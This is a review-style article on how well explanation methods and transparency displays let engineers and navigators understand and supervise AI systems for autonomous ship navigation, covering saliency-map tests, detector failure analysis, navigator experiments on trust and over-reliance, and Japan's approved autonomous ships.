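Finding a cue is easier than measuring how much a network depends on it. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, measured this dependence in networks that identify a ship's type. They tinted hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the correct type in 90% of the training pictures, although the real difference between types lay in the superstructure. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others in a way meant to remove the dependence on colour. They then recoloured the hulls and counted how often a correct answer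 changed.

| | Ordinary training | Most effective correction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed when the hull changed colour | 39% | 12% |
| Share of Grad-CAM map on the hull | 34% | 31% |
| Share of Integrated Gradients map on the hull | 21% | 20% |
| Share of RISE map on the hull | 12% | 12% |

After the correction, the dependence fell by more than two thirds, but the maps hardly changed. RISE, the method from which D-RISE derives, gave the hull no more weight than an evenly coloured map would have, which is about 12%, the hull's share of the picture. An inspector comparing Grad-CAM maps from before and after could easily have concluded that the correction had failed.

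Mohammad and Younis measure how much a network depends on different parts of a ship by changing the picture. They divide the ship into six parts, three of hull and three of superstructure, and replace parts with those of another ship in all 64 combinations. Pasting leaves visible seams, so they also swap in parts from ships of the same type and subtract the effect of these swaps. About two thirds of the uncorrected effect came from the seams and from ordinary differences between ships of one type.

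On 26 vessel types from the MARVEL dataset, the hull accounted for about 46% of the network's sensitivity. But when the researchers gave a ship the hull of another type, the network kept its original answer 73% of the time and switched to the hull's type in only 4.8% of cases. Changing the hull mostly made the network less certain without changing its answer. Six other training methods did not measurably reduce the hull's share on these ordinary pictures, and one raised it, so an explanation can identify a dependence that nobody yet knows how to remove.

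A ship's type matters to a planner because, under Rule 18 of the COLREGs, a power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of one engaged in fishing. But these experiments start from a picture of a known ship, so they do not show why a detector misses a ship.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map can also look convincing when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. A map that explains the trained network should change substantially as the learned weights are lost.

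Grad-CAM maps and plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, which traces sensitivity back to individual pixels but drops negative values on the way, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, though the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

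In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some maps still marked plausible parts of the object. The least sensitive maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. A ship against the sky has a clear outline, so such a map could seem to show that a network uses the hull to recognise ships, even if the network had learned nothing about them.

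Later work made these tests harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task and the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that scrambling the weights may not disrupt a network enough to guarantee a different explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the weight test as a check of faithfulness.

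In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on three detectors, scoring by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were random. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on the older SSD. On Faster R-CNN, also an older detector, Integrated Gradients scored 5 but Guided Backpropagation scored only 1, because a checkerboard pattern persisted whatever the weights were. They concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. They used only 15 pictures and no detector from the YOLO or DETR families, so a supplier of a ship system would have to repeat the test on its own network.

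Passing is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests and still barely registered the change in dependence that Mohammad and Younis measured.

### A location without a conclusion

For a detector, a saliency map partly repeats what the operator can already see. If the system draws a box around a wake and labels it "vessel", a bright patch on the wake confirms that the wake caused the detection. The patch does not explain which features of the wake, such as its shape, brightness or contrast with the water, led the network to classify it as a vessel.

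People tend to supply that missing step themselves. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) discusses a single picture, chosen for the purpose, of a whaling ship that a classifier scored at 28% for "training ship" and 20% for "patrol boat". A map marked the harpoon as the reason for the high military score, and the paper argues that an operator could use this to resolve the confusion. But the operator would have to recognise a harpoon and know that whalers carry them, and somebody who knew that might not need the map.

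Missed objects are harder to explain, because gradient methods trace an output back to the image and a missed boat produces no output. In medicine, *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with a network that labels whole breast X-rays. When the network confidently classed a cancer as normal, the Grad-CAM map showed no relevant activation.

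An investigator who knows where a missed boat was can learn more about why the detector missed it. D-RISE accepts a hand-drawn box and marks the parts of the image that would have supported a detection there. For a backpack that a detector had missed, it marked the straps, so the network had picked up some useful evidence. *DExT* (2022), which presents a set of tools for explaining detectors, reports that one missed motorcycle had scored 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. After a collision, AIS or radar records might show where to draw the box, but the method cannot help an officer on watch find a missed boat, because the officer would need to know where the boat was to draw the box.

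Other researchers look inside the detector for the step that failed. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, distinguish five possibilities:

- no candidate box covered the object
- the detector moved a good box off the object
- it gave the object the wrong label
- it classed the object as background
- it discarded a good box in favour of a worse one with a higher score

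On a standard set of everyday pictures, Faster R-CNN missed 29% of objects, most often because it mistook them for background. On pictures from robots exploring underground, this error caused 83% of its misses. On pictures of objects held at unusual angles, wrong labels were the main cause. A shipping company therefore cannot assume that a detector will fail at sea the same way it does on a standard benchmark.

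This diagnosis is more definite than a saliency map, and it suggests different remedies for different failures. However, it identifies only the component that failed. Knowing that the network classed a fishing boat as background is useful, but it does not explain why the network made that mistake with this boat and not the next one.

### Looking for the basic events in a fault tree

Safety engineers need to be able to list the causes of an accident. In fault tree analysis, they work backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, a ship might hit a small boat if the camera system, the radar and the officer all miss it. The camera system might miss the boat because the power fails, because salt covers the lens or because the network makes an error. The analysis continues until every branch ends in a basic event, a failure specific enough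 for engineers to define and, ideally, to give a probability.

A fault tree traces an accident back to specific events, such as a power failure. "Network error" is too vague to be one of them, and engineers cannot split it into more specific causes by inspecting parts, since nothing in the network has broken. Nico Jungbauer, of the German company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, starts from this problem in a 2026 proposal for approving autonomous ships. The established system-safety standard he discusses, MIL-STD-882E, is designed for deterministic software and offers too little guidance on machine learning. He proposes using explanation methods to find out, for instance, whether a network recognises a ship by its hull or merely by the texture of the water. Engineers could then replace "network error" in the tree with several concrete weaknesses. Separately, he proposes monitoring the network's uncertainty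 during operation.

The proposal's use of explanation methods is realistic, because engineers have time to run slow methods and check what they find. But a weakness such as "relies on water texture" is not yet a basic event, because it has no probability of its own. The event would be something like "a boat lies against a breakwater and the detector misses it", and engineers would need to know how often boats lie there and how often the detector then fails. If 2% of small boats lie against breakwaters, and the detector misses 30% of those but only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.6% + 0.98% = 1.58%. The new event then accounts for 38% of all misses, and the other 62% are still labelled only "AI error".

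Jungbauer's abstract does not say how engineers would know that they had found all the important weaknesses. They could partly check their list against difficulties that researchers have already identified. These include reflections and glare, which *eWaSR* (2023) describes, and small distant targets, for which Zhang, Ji and colleagues designed a detector in *Visual perception for long-distance and small target detection in autonomous maritime navigation*. Obstructed views are another. In *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024), false detections peaked when an artificial obstruction covered 50 to 60% of the view, and beyond that the detector often found nothing. Saliency maps alone could easily miss some weaknesses. *Learning Maritime Obstacle Detection from Weak Annotations by Scaffolding* (2021) notes that ship detectors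 do not cover swimmers, buoys or debris, and Grad-CAM cannot produce a map for "swimmer" if the detector has no score for it.

Planting faults in a detector would test how well a team can find its weaknesses. One team could train a detector with ten hidden faults, like the blue dot or the tinted hulls, and another could look for them without knowing what they were. If the second team found only six, nobody should assume its list of the real detector's weaknesses is complete. Finding all ten would be encouraging, though natural weaknesses may be harder to find than artificial ones.

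The most direct evidence would come from new misses that were not used to draw up the list. If 300 such misses all matched listed events, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% for the share of misses in similar traffic that have unlisted causes. Collecting 300 misses from a detector that misses one small boat in a hundred would take about 30,000 sightings with known positions. The matching would also have to be strict, because almost any missed boat is small, distant or near some glare. Engineers could record the conditions in each picture before running the detector, and afterwards edit out the supposed cause of each miss to see whether the detector then finds the boat.

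Even then, the tree should keep a basic event for unexplained misses, with a rate measured in tests. After retraining the network, engineers would have to repeat both the search for weaknesses and the tests.

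## Experiments and surveys with navigators

An engineer can spend weeks searching a detector for weaknesses, but a navigator called to a screen may have a minute to decide whether to let the ship continue. Under the MASS Code, that navigator is expected to understand and interpret the system's outputs. Researchers have used simulators, interviews and questionnaires to study how well people do this. The studies are small, and most test whether a display helps navigators follow a system that is working properly, although for supervision it matters more whether they notice when the system is wrong.

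### What navigators want to know

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, interviewed nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them students, after they had sailed three-ship encounters in a bridge simulator. In some runs they had help from AIM, a system from the Finnish company Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed. Its "play ahead" function projects the traffic forward on the chart to show how a manoeuvre would turn out. The participants thought this function contributed most to safety. They also wanted to know how and why AIM arrived at its suggestions, and more than once called it a "black box" that one would hesitate to trust.

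AIM works mainly by mathematical calculation, so it is not opaque in the way a neural network is. It assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed, and for these runs the researchers set its limits at a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of 20 to 24 minutes. An engineer could probably have explained any of its suggestions. The navigators complained about information missing from the screen, so replacing a neural network with a planner that engineers can explain would not satisfy them unless the screen also improved.

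The navigators judged the AIM system largely by whether it agreed with them. If a suggestion early in an encounter differed from their own plan, they criticised it strongly and soon disregarded the system. If the early suggestions matched their plan, they were more tolerant of later differences. This is a poor way to decide how far to trust a system, because agreement in the easy part of an encounter is weak evidence of how well the system will handle the difficult part.

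In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, acted as shore-based operators responsible for eight ships. When a ship raised a red flag, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. A screen showed a proposed route, without reasons, and the ship followed it unless the student intervened. The students did not know that the system was a mock-up and that an experienced navigator had chosen the routes in advance. In four of the eight scenarios, the route was deliberately worse than it could have been, though it would not have caused a collision.

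On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 on average and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44. Two of the seven said that none of its suggestions had been misleading. The article does not report how often the students followed the four poorer routes, so it is unclear whether they caught the errors.

One of the poorer routes confused nearly all of the students. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the route would have taken own ship behind the first and then to port, to increase its distance from the second. The students thought the route would pass ahead of both. Either a sentence of explanation or a picture of where the three ships would be a few minutes later would have corrected this. All seven students asked for a function that would show such a picture by fast-forwarding the encounter. Four wanted to know which COLREG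 rules the system was applying and why, three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account, and two wanted a ranked list of alternatives.

Fast-forwarding is a form of transparency that is easy to provide with an ordinary planner. Citing a rule number is closer to an explanation, but software can cite a rule that did not affect the turn.

For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed eleven navigators and drew up a longer list of the information supervisors need. Showing all of it at once would probably overload them. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues therefore sorted the information into layers. They put the system's decision first because they reasoned that a supervisor wants to know whether the ship will avoid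 the collision before asking how the system worked that out.

In their illustration, the first layer shows own ship's planned track in six-minute steps, the letters "GW" for "give way" and an upcoming 12-degree turn to starboard. The second layer adds the system's analysis. It shows the ship on a collision course in red and another ship that affected the choice of manoeuvre in orange. It also labels the type of encounter and marks the directions in which own ship is free to turn. The third layer adds the inputs, including every ship the system has identified and the state of its sensors.

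### Measuring what a supervisor has understood

To find out whether such layers help, researchers often measure situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. One widely used test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley devised in the late 1980s. The experimenter stops the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. In the earlier crossing, the experimenter might test perception by asking for the other ship's bearing (045°), understanding by asking which ship must give way (own ship), and projection by asking how far apart the ships will be in six minutes if neither turns (2.3 miles). *Bridging the gap* (Bury, Khalique and Kaminski, 2024) reports that SAGAT was the most effective of several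 techniques that Liverpool John Moores University tried with cadets and junior officers.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system's display in sixteen traffic situations, half of them simple and half complex. The experiment used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

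More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. At every level of transparency, complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and lengthened the time navigators needed to understand the system. However, when the display showed more, they understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. They took longer to grasp the system's decisions and plans when the display also included its reasoning. That delay would hardly matter in the earlier crossing, with 14 minutes to go, but it could matter to an operator with 60 seconds, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses.

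Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, had less consistent results. They developed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, tested them on students and licensed navigators in a simulator, and measured awareness with SAGAT. The participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, much as the seven students had asked to fast-forward. But the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Navigators who can see what the ship is about to do may find it easier to leave the decision to the system, so their preferences are a doubtful guide to which display is safest.

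Both experiments assume that the system has reasoning to display. A rule-based planner can report which ship it classed as the main danger because its programmer defined a variable for that. A learned planner may have no such variable, so the red and orange colouring would have to come from a post hoc method, and navigators could not tell from the display if that method had picked the wrong ship.

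SAGAT would not necessarily reveal the mistake. The experimenter can check answers about traffic against the simulator, which holds every ship's true position. To check an answer about why the system is turning, the experimenter needs to know the true reason, which nobody knows if the planner is opaque. If the experimenter scores answers against the display instead, a navigator who has learned a false reason from it gets full marks.

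### Naming the cost that favours a manoeuvre

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a planner whose reasons are available. It simulates a set of candidate paths, each with a different change to the autopilot's course or speed, and gives each path τ a total cost

φ(τ) = Σ f(τ),

where each f stands for one objective. There are seven of these costs. They cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from what the ship was already doing. The planner picks the path with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every five seconds.

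People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation answers that narrower question. The software compares the chosen path τ* with an alternative τ′ and names the cost for which

f(τ′) − f(τ*)

is largest, in other words the objective on which the chosen path most improves on the alternative. It then turns the cost into something a navigator would recognise, such as a CPA or a COLREG rule number, and inserts it into a prepared sentence.

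Suppose the planner chooses a turn to 060° in the earlier crossing, with these invented costs:

| | Turn to 060° (chosen) | Hold course, 000° | Turn to 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| COLREG compliance | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Departure from planned course | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 60 | 18 |

Compared with holding course, the starboard turn's largest improvement is in collision risk (48), so the explanation would say that the turn gives a CPA of two miles instead of zero. Compared with turning to port, its only improvement is in COLREG compliance, so the explanation would cite the rule.

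These explanations are faithful in that they use the planner's own numbers, but they can still mislead because the largest saving did not necessarily decide the choice. If collision risk is left out of the table, the turn to 060° totals 6 points and holding course totals 10, so the turn is still preferred. An officer would therefore be wrong to conclude that, without the collision risk, the planner would have chosen holding course over this turn. The explanation also leaves out the chosen path's disadvantages, here the 6 points for leaving the planned course.

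A learned planner that only scores headings has no separate costs to compare. The sub-task critics described earlier do have separate costs, but they do not steer the ship.

Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced officers, all of whom held or had held management-level certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters: one ship head-on, one ship crossing, two ships head-on, and two ships crossing, where own ship had to give way to one and stand on for the other. The screen showed the proposed path beside the original route and one alternative that the researchers thought a seafarer was likely to consider. The officers could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the manoeuvre. Own ship was modelled on an eight-metre boat that turns quickly, the water was calm, and the planner had the exact positions of the other vessels.

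The officers accepted the planner's manoeuvre in twelve of the sixteen cases. Three of the four refusals came in the encounter with two ships head-on, where three officers wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. Explaining the planner's costs could not have resolved these refusals, because the planner could not make an agreement by radio. The fourth officer accepted the planner's manoeuvre in this encounter, and one participant said that the comparison with alternatives had helped them accept it.

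In the questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system but were less sure the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. They also reported more workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the chart was clear enough, while another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study had no comparison run without explanations, so the twelve acceptances don't show that the explanations changed anyone's decision. Jose and colleagues add that novelty may account for some of the enthusiasm.

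They suggest showing explanations on demand. That would reduce clutter, but it may not make people better at judging advice, because an operator who has not noticed a problem has little reason to ask for an explanation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that operators of uncrewed vehicles who could choose how much the system revealed were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting.

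### Trust, over-reliance and lost skill

Researchers often measure trust rather than the ability to catch errors, which is harder to measure. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 26 participants during encounters with a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust rose slowly while the autonomous ship sailed normally, fell sharply while it chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Trust was higher when the manoeuvre complied with the rules and was well timed, and lower when the ship acted very early or at the last moment.

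These participants reasonably responded to what the ship did, but trust based on correct manoeuvres is misplaced if they were correct for the wrong reason.

The largest group of seafarers took part in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey by Doreen Jirak and colleagues at the University of Antwerp and the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of 166 people who opened the survey between December 2025 and April 2026, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and some were students.

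Respondents looked at still pictures from an electronic chart and an AIS display and imagined being the master, called late to the bridge. They wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same pictures with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The first scenario was clear-cut, while the second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The researchers prepared the images themselves, without a working assistant, and made every recommendation correct.

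Trust did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements, such as that they could trust it. They found its output easy to understand. Most disagreed that they had changed their intentions after seeing it, though slightly less so in the ambiguous scenario.

The respondents' own assessments generally matched the correct ones before the assistant appeared, so they had little to change, and this last result doesn't show that they were thinking independently. Their stable trust is also unsurprising, since the assistant made no mistakes in either scenario. Respondents could find two importance scores easy to read and still be unable to tell what the assistant would do if the other ship came closer. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores cannot guarantee that inference.

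In written comments, some respondents said that the assistant would give young officers confidence and save time. Others feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", or that juniors would never learn to judge traffic. They also pointed out that a failed sensor or a false GPS signal could produce wrong advice. The navigators who tried AIM also worried about complacency and loss of skill, and argued that training in the COLREGs would matter more with such tools.

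Neither study measured whether any of this happens. Lost skill would take months or years to appear, and a simulator session lasts a few hours. Over-reliance can be tested in one session, but only if the advice is sometimes wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. How often people agree with a system measures neither, because when the system is always right, researchers can't distinguish a person who accepts everything from one with perfect judgement.

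### What the navigator studies left out

Among the studies that tested advice or displays with navigators, none reported using a neural network to choose the manoeuvres, and only one included deliberately poor advice.

| Study | Participants | Source of the advice | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | 19 navigators and students | Wärtsilä's AIM, mainly mathematical calculation | None reported |
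| Madsen and colleagues, 2023 | 7 students | Routes chosen by a navigator | Four poor routes out of eight, shown without reasons |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | A collision-avoidance system with designed displays | None reported |
| Madsen and colleagues, 2024 | Students and licensed navigators | A collision-avoidance system with added display layers | None reported |
| Jose and colleagues | 4 officers | An optimisation planner with seven readable costs | None |
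| Jirak and colleagues | 66 seafarers and students | Images prepared by the researchers | None |

These were reasonable choices for the questions the researchers asked. Testing whether an orange symbol is clearer than a table doesn't require a neural network, and false explanations would confuse the comparison. The results support showing navigators the planned track and a projection of the traffic. They do not show how navigators would fare with explanations computed from an opaque network, some of which would be false without anyone on board knowing which. A display that gives the wrong reasons could still pass all of these tests.

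### When the advice or the explanation is wrong

Outside shipping, researchers have often given people wrong advice on purpose. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one of them and was wrong a quarter of the time. Each student made 100 choices with a basic display and 100 with a detailed one, which showed the factors the software had included and how each had changed its calculation. When the software left out a factor, such as rain on the route, the graph on the detailed display had no symbol for it. The display thus showed the software's calculation accurately even when the advice was wrong, so students could find the mistake by comparing the display with the map.

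With the detailed display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the software more, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

An average over all decisions can hide this. Suppose people with a basic display accept 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, and that a detailed display raises the first figure to 90% and leaves the second alone. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, the share of right decisions rises from 75% to 82.5%, though nobody has caught a single extra error. A common measure of how well people tell good advice from bad is

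d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H and F are the shares of correct and wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In this example d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.53, which looks like better judgement. The companion measure of bias,

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

moves from −0.29 to −0.51, and the more negative value means a stronger leaning towards agreement. Better acceptance of good advice is worth having, but the reason for putting a supervisor over a collision-avoidance system is to stop the bad manoeuvres, and people in this example still let through 40% of them.

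The same experiment tested whether it helps to know how confident the software is. For half of the students, the software labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students rejected wrong advice more often when confidence was lower, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and overall they did no better than the other students. A detector's confidence score might similarly lead an officer on the bridge to check doubtful detections more carefully but also dismiss some real boats among them.

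Explanations have also failed to help in other tasks. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether these were right or wrong, and the human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people matched their reliance on the AI to whether it was correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which confidence was low, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI assistance made people much more accurate than they were unaided where the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong.

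*AI Knows Best?* (2025), however, cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. In that study, misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and people were more likely to question the AI when its picture and words conflicted. This suggests that two independent explanations could help an officer on the bridge. If a heat map marks the wake but the text cites the hull, the officer has a reason to look out of the window. If both explanations contain the same mistake, though, they would be worse than a single explanation.

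In all these experiments the advice was wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested wrong explanations of correct behaviour. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each scenario had three versions with identical, lawful driving. The car correctly stated what it was doing and why in one version, gave a wrong reason for a correctly described action in another, and got both wrong in the third. False explanations reduced people's comfort in relying on the car and even their rating of its driving. The effect grew with the severity of the error.

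On a ship, such a reaction could lead a supervisor to take over from a planner that was about to act correctly. But the participants reacted to the errors only because they noticed them. Kaufman and colleagues note that people with ordinary driving knowledge can often spot a false statement about traffic, and they cite other research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations. A navigator would quickly notice a display that announced a turn to port during a turn to starboard. A false claim that the ship turned to give way under Rule 15 is much harder to catch, and a navigator's expertise may make it more believable.

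Wrong advice is harder to catch when it is rare. People who receive wrong advice a quarter of the time get practice in doubting it, but a commercial system might go months without an obvious mistake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises an earlier experiment that compared more and less reliable software. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but did not eliminate their tendency to accept it from the more reliable software, perhaps because they had stopped checking the display closely.

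Testing how the faithfulness of explanations affects navigators would require a learned planner whose real reason for turning is known. Researchers could train one to turn towards its destination and confirm this by moving the destination while keeping the traffic the same. In the first few encounters, the destination would lie to starboard, so the ship would appear to give way correctly. One group of navigators would read that the ship was following Rule 15, while another would see that the turn disappears when the destination moves. In later encounters, the destination would lie to port, and the researchers would record which navigators intervened before the ship turned across the other ship's bow.

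Such a test would need many more people than any of the navigator studies had. Researchers would need about 350 judgements of bad manoeuvres in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share that navigators stop, at the usual 5% significance level. If each navigator judged four bad manoeuvres, each group would need nearly 90 navigators, even if each person's judgements were independent. The seven students who each saw four poor routes made 28 such judgements in total.

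## Sea trials, approvals and accident investigations

Ships in commercial service can supply evidence that a few hours in a simulator cannot, if their operators publish what happens. The Japanese government approved four autonomous ships between December 2025 and March 2026. All four belong to MEGURI2040, a programme that the grant-making Nippon Foundation launched in 2020 to ease crew shortages and reduce accidents caused by human error.

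### Four approved ships in Japan

The routes and approval dates below come from The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

| Ship | Type | Route | Passed government inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho | December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | January 2026 |
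| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship | Kushiro to Hitachi | March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

The Nippon Foundation puts the ships at "Level 4", a term borrowed from road vehicles, meaning that the system can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. On Genbu, automation covers the bridge, the engine department and docking, according to the Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026). Engineers added the system to Olympia Dream Seto, an existing ferry. It has berthed automatically at Tonosho, a narrow and difficult port, according to *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

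Level 4 describes what a system can do, and a crew may use much less of it. The ferry began with familiarisation voyages, and its crew can take manual control in danger, according to Nation Thailand's *World's 1st autonomous passenger ship to start service in Japan* (2025). According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the ferry's operator told reporters that it would use the autonomous functions fully once the crew knew the system better. By June 2026, The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) had described Genbu and the roll-on/roll-off ship as fully autonomous on regular routes.

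ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, certified the ship Genbu on 26 January 2026, and the transport ministry passed it on 28 January. The ministry's inspection includes tests of whether sensors, planners and other components properly perform tasks that the crew used to do. ClassNK based its guidelines on experience from demonstration projects, according to MarineLink (2026). NYK (2026), a shipping group in the programme, reports that engineers also used simulation during design. The Foundation's announcement gives neither the number of test encounters nor the pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the inspection was.

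It is also unclear what deep learning does on these ships. The Foundation's two longer accounts mention cameras, radar and route planners but don't identify any component as a neural network. Networks may well recognise vessels in the camera images, as they do in other commercial products, but the published descriptions don't establish this, and they give no reason to think that a network chooses the manoeuvres.

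### How often crews took over

The Foundation's accounts of the four ships contain no figures on how often crews intervened, but it published a related figure for an earlier trial. In early 2022, the container ship Suzaku sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. The autonomous system operated for 97.4% of the outbound route and 99.7% of the return, with temporary switches to manual control, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Targeting 2025 for Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2022).

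MarineLink (2022) reports a sailing time of 40 hours. If both legs took equally long and the percentages refer to time, the crew steered for about 31 minutes on the way out and 4 minutes on the way back. The 31 minutes could have been one long takeover in an empty stretch of water or thirty short ones, each just before a near miss. Only the second case would be alarming, but the percentage would be the same in both.

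Suzaku also carried out 107 automatic collision-avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg, according to Ship Technology. Even if all 107 had been faultless and typical of future traffic, the rule of three would only give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3%. The count may also make the system look more reliable than it was, because an encounter in which the crew took over early might not be recorded as a failed automatic manoeuvre.

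Sea trial records would be more useful if they listed every time an officer took over from the system, with the traffic at the time, the manoeuvre the system had planned and the officer's reason for intervening. Engineers could then simulate what would have happened if the officer had waited. Without these details, a low takeover rate could mean either that the system handles traffic well or that officers trust it too much.

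MarineLink describes Suzaku as powered by deep learning from the company Orca AI, which could mean that deep learning is used for recognition, planning or both. The 17-ton boat that Cui and colleagues tested is a much clearer case of a network choosing manoeuvres at sea.

Elsewhere, approval has also moved faster than the publication of operating data. The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that DNV has given type approval to Avikus' HiNAS Control, which still requires an officer on the bridge. In August 2026, ClassNK joined a project to verify the performance of Samsung Heavy Industries' autonomous navigation system on a working Evergreen ship. According to MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026), ClassNK will check fuel and emissions savings. It could use much the same arrangement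 to count takeovers and near misses, which would provide better evidence about safety.

A senior official of Japan's transport ministry said in March that the ministry would analyse data from the four ships as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030. The ferry's data should also inform the international talks on the mandatory MASS Code. If the ministry publishes the number of takeovers per encounter, other governments will be able to compare it with results from their own trials.

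### Collisions between navy drone boats

The best-known recent accident involving drone boats has revealed little about neural networks. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two vessels. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes this as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between drone vessels.

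TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) summarises the Reuters findings on this and related incidents as software problems and communication failures, with human error also playing a role. That does not implicate a neural network. The moving boat might have failed to detect the drifting one, detected it but planned badly, or followed a command that left no room for avoidance. Investigators could probably tell which from the boats' logs, but not from video of the impact.

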